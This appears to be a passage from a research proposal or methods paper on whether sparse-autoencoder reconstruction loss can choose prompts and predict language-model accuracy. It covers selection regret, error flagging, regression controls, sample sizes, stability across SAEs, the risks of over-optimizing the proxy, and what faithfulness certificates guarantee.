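Selection regret is the accuracy lost by not using the best available prompt. If $\hat{p}$ is the chosen prompt,

$$\text{regret} = \max_p A(p) - A(\hat{p})$$

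Like Ma and colleagues, researchers can also express it as a share of the range from the worst result to the best.

Suppose five prompts give these results:

| Prompt | Average loss | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| A | 410 | 79% |
| B | 425 | 82% |
| C | 430 | 80% |
| D | 445 | 83% |
| E | 450 | 81% |

Choosing the prompt with the highest loss selects E, which scores 81%, while the best prompt, D, scores 83%. The regret is this 2-point gap, which is half the accuracy range. A random choice would also score 81% on average, so choosing by loss gains nothing here, even though the correlation between loss and accuracy is 0.64. A study should therefore report regret as well as the correlation.

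The prompt with the highest test score probably ranks first partly by luck. Researchers can reduce this problem by finding the best prompt on half of the items and measuring regret on the other half. SAE-GPS can also have negative regret, because it switches prompts between items and may beat every fixed prompt. Comparing it with the best prompt for each item would be too strict. If 16% of prompts get a hard review right, at least one of 15 random prompts will do so 93% of the time, often by luck.

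### Catching wrong answers and estimating accuracy

For flagging, researchers could set the threshold so that it flags 10% of right answers by mistake, and then count how many wrong answers it catches. With 81% accuracy on the 1,120 restaurant reviews, that means about 91 false alarms. The number of wrong answers caught depends on the AUC. The table assumes normally distributed scores with equal spread for right and wrong answers:

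| AUC | Share of wrong answers caught | Out of 213 wrong answers |
|---|---|---|
| 0.55 | 13% | 29 |
| 0.70 | 29% | 62 |
| 0.85 | 57% | 122 |

Measures that need no SAE already predict accuracy fairly well. *Free Lunch Uncertainty* (2026) tested several entropy measures on MATH500, a set of mathematics problems, using a seven-billion-parameter Qwen model. Average entropy per token had an AUC of 0.70, and the best measure of entropy over the whole sequence had an AUC of 0.85.

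Flagging is useful if the model can decline to answer. Patel and colleagues used three SAE features to decide which questions a model should answer. Its accuracy rose from 62% on all questions to 81% on the 53% it answered, which implies that it would have got about 41% of the declined questions right. Reconstruction loss should be tested the same way, with the model answering the same share of questions.

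To test whether reconstruction loss can estimate accuracy, researchers should fit a formula that predicts accuracy from the loss on some tasks, then measure its average error on others. They should compare that error with the error from labelling a small sample and measuring accuracy directly. If true accuracy is 80%, a sample of 100 labelled items gives a standard error of 4 points, so a proxy that is usually off by more than 4 points is less accurate than labelling 100 items.

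### Choices to make before testing

Researchers should choose the layer, token, SAE and direction of the correlation on development tasks, such as news topics and emotions, then keep these choices fixed when testing on sentiment and exam questions. They also need to state the expected direction separately for each use, or they could count a correlation of either sign as a success.

If researchers picked the best layer and direction after seeing the results, they would find an average gain of about 1.0 point even if the loss were useless at all six layers that Cho and colleagues tried. This estimate assumes that each measured gain has an independent standard error of 0.6 points. The layers of a real model are tested on the same items, so their errors are not independent and this false gain would probably be smaller.

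The measure can also vary a lot between layers. In *From Concept Alignment to Causal Grounding* (2026), FVU on a logic test ranged from 0.01 to 0.18 across the layers of Qwen3-1.7B. It was highest in the early and middle layers and lowest in the late ones.

Researchers need to choose the token at which they measure the loss just as carefully. For long solutions, they might prefer to average the loss over the generated tokens instead of measuring it at the last input token, but the model would then have to generate every candidate answer, and SAE-GPS would save much less computation.

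### Does the loss add anything to simpler measures?

Researchers could first test raw loss, normalised error and activation length alone as ways of choosing prompts from the same candidates. If length does as well as loss, the SAE isn't needed. They could then use a nested regression, which compares a regression model with and without the loss as a predictor.

Let $z_{pi}$ be the logarithm of the reconstruction loss for prompt $p$ and item $i$. Let $c_{pi}$ be a list of four simpler measures:

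- the logarithm of the activation's squared length
- prompt length in tokens, including the test item
- the logarithm of the perplexity of that whole input
- the entropy of the model's answer

A bar means an average over prompts for one item. The baseline model is

$$\operatorname{logit} P(y_{pi}=1) = \alpha + a_p + b_i + \beta_W \cdot (c_{pi}-\bar{c}_i) + \beta_B \cdot \bar{c}_i$$

and the full model adds two terms to its right-hand side:

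$$+\;\gamma_W\,(z_{pi}-\bar{z}_i) + \gamma_B\,\bar{z}_i$$

The logit is the logarithm of the odds of a right answer. The terms $a_p$ and $b_i$ account for how good each prompt is in general and how easy each item is in general. The coefficient $\gamma_W$ measures whether the loss helps choose a prompt for a given item, and $\gamma_B$ measures whether it helps tell hard items from easy ones. Cho and colleagues' results suggest that $\gamma_W$ should be positive and $\gamma_B$ negative, at least before the simpler measures are added. If one unit of $z$ is one standard deviation within an item, the earlier rough estimate for restaurant reviews corresponds to a $\gamma_W$ of about 0.16.

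The statistical model does not need normalised error as well as loss. The logarithm of the loss is the sum of the logarithms of the activation's squared length and the normalised error, so once the model includes log length, adding the logarithm of either the loss or the normalised error gives the same fit.

The baseline should include answer entropy because it is a strong predictor of accuracy. *Reinforcement Inference* (2026) ran DeepSeek-v3.2 on 12,032 questions from MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU. Average entropy was 0.844 nats for right answers and 1.567 nats for wrong ones. In tests by Kantamneni and colleagues, SAE probes added little to simple methods, so reconstruction loss may not add much either.

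If $\gamma_W$ falls to about zero once entropy is included, the loss would add no information beyond entropy, but it could still be a substitute that takes less compute. The loss is available at layer 28, while entropy requires running every candidate through the whole model.

With hundreds of thousands of answers, even a tiny $\gamma_W$ can be statistically significant. Researchers should therefore check whether the full model predicts better on held-out prompts and items, and decide beforehand how large an improvement would matter. For instance, they could decide that the loss fails as a way to choose prompts unless it gives at least half a point less regret than choosing by entropy.

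They should also vary the prompt format. Nourbakhsh and colleagues found that the effects of changing SAE features were not stable across equivalent prompt formats or different orders of the answer options. $\gamma_W$ would not be much use if its sign changed when the options were reordered.

### Why 22,400 answers are not 22,400 independent observations

Testing 20 prompts on 1,120 reviews gives 22,400 answers, but these aren't independent, because reviews differ in difficulty and prompts differ in quality. In the earlier example, the model gets four fifths of the reviews right with 97% of prompts and the other fifth right with 16%. Treating all the answers as independent would give a standard error of 0.26 percentage points for overall accuracy. Accounting for differences in difficulty between reviews raises it to about 1.0 point.

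A mixed-effects model deals with this by treating $a_p$ and $b_i$ as random draws from a population of prompts and a population of items. Ideally, it would also let $\gamma_W$ vary between tasks, since the loss may predict accuracy better on some tasks than on others.

The two-way bootstrap is simpler and also works for regret. Researchers draw a new set of prompts and a new set of items, both with replacement, and recompute the result from the matching answers. After a few thousand repetitions, the middle 95% of the results gives an interval. These intervals tend to be a little too wide. Resampling only the items would make them too narrow, because it would ignore the variation that comes from the choice of prompts.

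### How many prompts and items?

A study would need about 220 prompts to estimate a between-prompt correlation of 0.5 to within roughly 0.1 (a 95% interval of 0.39 to 0.59 by the Fisher method). Ideally, no two prompts would share exemplars, so with two exemplars per label the study would need 440 examples of each label.

The other uses mostly need more test items:

| Goal | Sample needed |
|---|---|
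| Between-prompt correlation of 0.5, to within about 0.1 | 220 prompts |
| Between-prompt correlation of 0.8, to within about 0.1 | 53 prompts |
| Detecting a gain of 3.0 points from choosing prompts | 440 items |
| Detecting a gain of 1.3 points | 2,300 items |
| Share of wrong answers caught, to within 5 points | 385 wrong answers, or about 2,000 items at 81% accuracy |

The figures for gains are the minimum number of test items needed for an 80% chance of detecting each gain at the 5% significance level. They come from $N \approx 7.84\,v/g^2$, where $N$ is the number of items, $g$ is the gain as a fraction, and $v$ is the average variance of an item's result across prompts. In the example above, $v$ is 0.05. The restaurant test set is large enough to detect a gain of 3.0 points but not one of 1.3.

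Estimating how well reconstruction loss predicts accuracy requires many tasks, because each task provides only one data point. With 30 tasks, an observed correlation of 0.5 would have a 95% confidence interval from 0.17 to 0.73. The SAE-GPS experiments used three tasks, which is far too few for this estimate.

### Would another SAE rank the prompts the same way?

A reliable proxy shouldn't depend on one particular SAE. Researchers could test this with 36 SAEs, covering every combination of two widths, three sparsity levels, three training seeds and two families, such as JumpReLU and TopK. They would need to run the language model only once, because they could save its activations and pass them through every SAE. For 220 prompts and 1,120 reviews, the activations from one layer of Gemma 2 9B take up less than 2 gigabytes at two bytes per number.

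Retraining an SAE from a different random start changes many of its features, but the loss is probably more stable. Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, trained 96 TopK SAEs on the same layer of GPT-2, varying only the seed. On average, a feature from one SAE had a close match in about 75% of the others. Features that rarely recurred contributed little to reconstruction. Switching them off barely reduced the explained variance, even when the researchers switched off four times as many of these features as stable ones.

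*Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (Chanin, 2026) also found reconstruction measures unusually dependable. It compared four similar SAE variants, each trained with three seeds. Only seven of 34 measures clearly distinguished differences between the variants from noise between and within training runs, and four of those seven measured reconstruction. But both studies averaged over a lot of text. Prompts for the same review may differ in loss by only a few percent, and retraining the SAE with a new seed could change their order without changing the average.

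The additional SAEs might not need much training data. In *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026) compared SAEs trained on 5 to 50 million tokens with others trained on 500 million. The SAEs trained on less data often nearly matched the others on loss recovered, but they didn't find the same features. For one type of SAE on Gemma 2 2B, only 2% of features closely matched those of the 500-million-token version after 5 million tokens, and 29% after 50 million. This difference would matter less for a proxy that uses only the total reconstruction loss. But loss recovered measures the effect on next-token predictions, so a study would have to check the squared error itself.

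Sparsity could matter more than width in making reconstruction loss a reliable proxy. Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Active Budget Can Kill Sensitivity*, varied both in TopK SAEs for GPT-2 and tested whether features stayed active on paraphrased text. Raising K from 32 to 128 reduced the chance that a rare feature stayed active from 64.5% to 49.7%, while making the SAE four times as wide changed it by less than 2 percentage points. Yet reconstruction improved as K rose, with error falling from 1.35 to 0.89 in the widest SAEs.

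Huang and colleagues did not test whether paraphrasing changes the loss. The loss may change little, because a feature that is barely selected has about the same score as the one that replaces it. Researchers could check this by rewording each review and seeing whether the same prompt still has the highest loss.

The results of Engels and colleagues suggest that SAEs of different widths would agree to some extent. But agreement wouldn't be enough, since all 36 SAEs would also agree if their losses only reflected prompt length. The study should therefore repeat the nested regression and the regret calculation for each SAE.

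### Searching for prompts with a very high loss

Choosing among 15 ordinary prompts is only mild optimization of the proxy. A much larger search might find prompts that raise the loss but leave accuracy unchanged or reduce it.

If loss and accuracy kept the same linear relationship, searching more candidates would do no harm but would soon bring little extra benefit. The expected maximum of draws from a standard normal distribution is 1.74 for 15 draws and 3.24 for 1,000, so a gain of 3.0 points with 15 candidates would become about 5.6 points with 1,000.

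A few unusual prompts can turn the expected gain in accuracy into a drop. Suppose one candidate in 1,000 is garbled text that always has the highest loss and leads to accuracy 20 points below average. With 15 candidates, the search would include a garbled prompt only 1.5% of the time, and the expected gain would still be about 2.7 points. With 1,000 candidates, it would include one 63% of the time, and the expected drop would be nearly 11 points.

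Long activation vectors can also cause a high loss. Ghosh and colleagues also trained SAEs on activations chosen to be as far apart as possible. When they kept 1% of the activations in Gemma 2 2B, those were 29% longer than average, compared with 19% longer when they kept 10%. If an SAE missed the same share of each vector, one that was 29% longer would have a loss about 66% higher. A search for extreme losses may therefore mostly find vectors of extreme length.

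The danger is greater if a program edits the prompts to raise the loss, since it can produce text that no random draw of exemplars would contain. A study could measure accuracy with 5, 15, 50, 200 and 1,000 candidates, and then with edited prompts. If accuracy stopped rising while the loss kept rising, researchers would know where to stop the search. Limiting the search to clean exemplars from the same dataset would remove the most obvious failures, but it would still allow long prompts and activations with large norms.

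### What certificates of faithfulness guarantee

There are mathematical guarantees for SAEs, but they concern something else. Bandyopadhyay and Ekbal (2026), in *When Can We Trust the Sparse Lens?*, replace a model's activations with SAE reconstructions and use the patched model to put an upper limit on the original model's average next-token loss. Before allowing for sampling error, the limit is

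$$R(\text{original}) \le R(\text{patched}) + \epsilon + \Delta\,\eta$$

Here $R$ is the average next-token loss, and the patched model can use only SAE features that appeared in a calibration sample. The term $\epsilon$ is the average change in next-token loss caused by the reconstruction, $\eta$ is the share of inputs that need a feature missing from the sample, and $\Delta$ is the largest possible difference in loss.

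For layer 30 of Llama 3 8B, the three terms are 6.21, 0.92 and 0.05 bits. The allowance for sampling error with 10,000 test sequences adds 0.75, for a limit of about 7.9 bits. A model that gave every token the same probability would score 16.97, so the certificate shows that the SAE keeps much of what the model uses for prediction. At layers 4, 8, 12 and 16, the limit would stay above 16.97 with any number of test sequences. This may be partly because Bandyopadhyay and Ekbal allowed 64 active features per token, while the SAEs were trained with 192. The certificates also became uninformative on random tokens.

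None of this guarantees that reconstruction loss predicts accuracy. The certificate bounds an average over web text, so it does not apply to a particular prompt, review or exam question. Its formula does not include accuracy, so it would be the same whether high reconstruction loss went with right answers or wrong ones. A failed certificate also does not rule out SAE-GPS at that layer, because the method only needs a loss that ranks prompts usefully and never uses the reconstruction to produce an answer.
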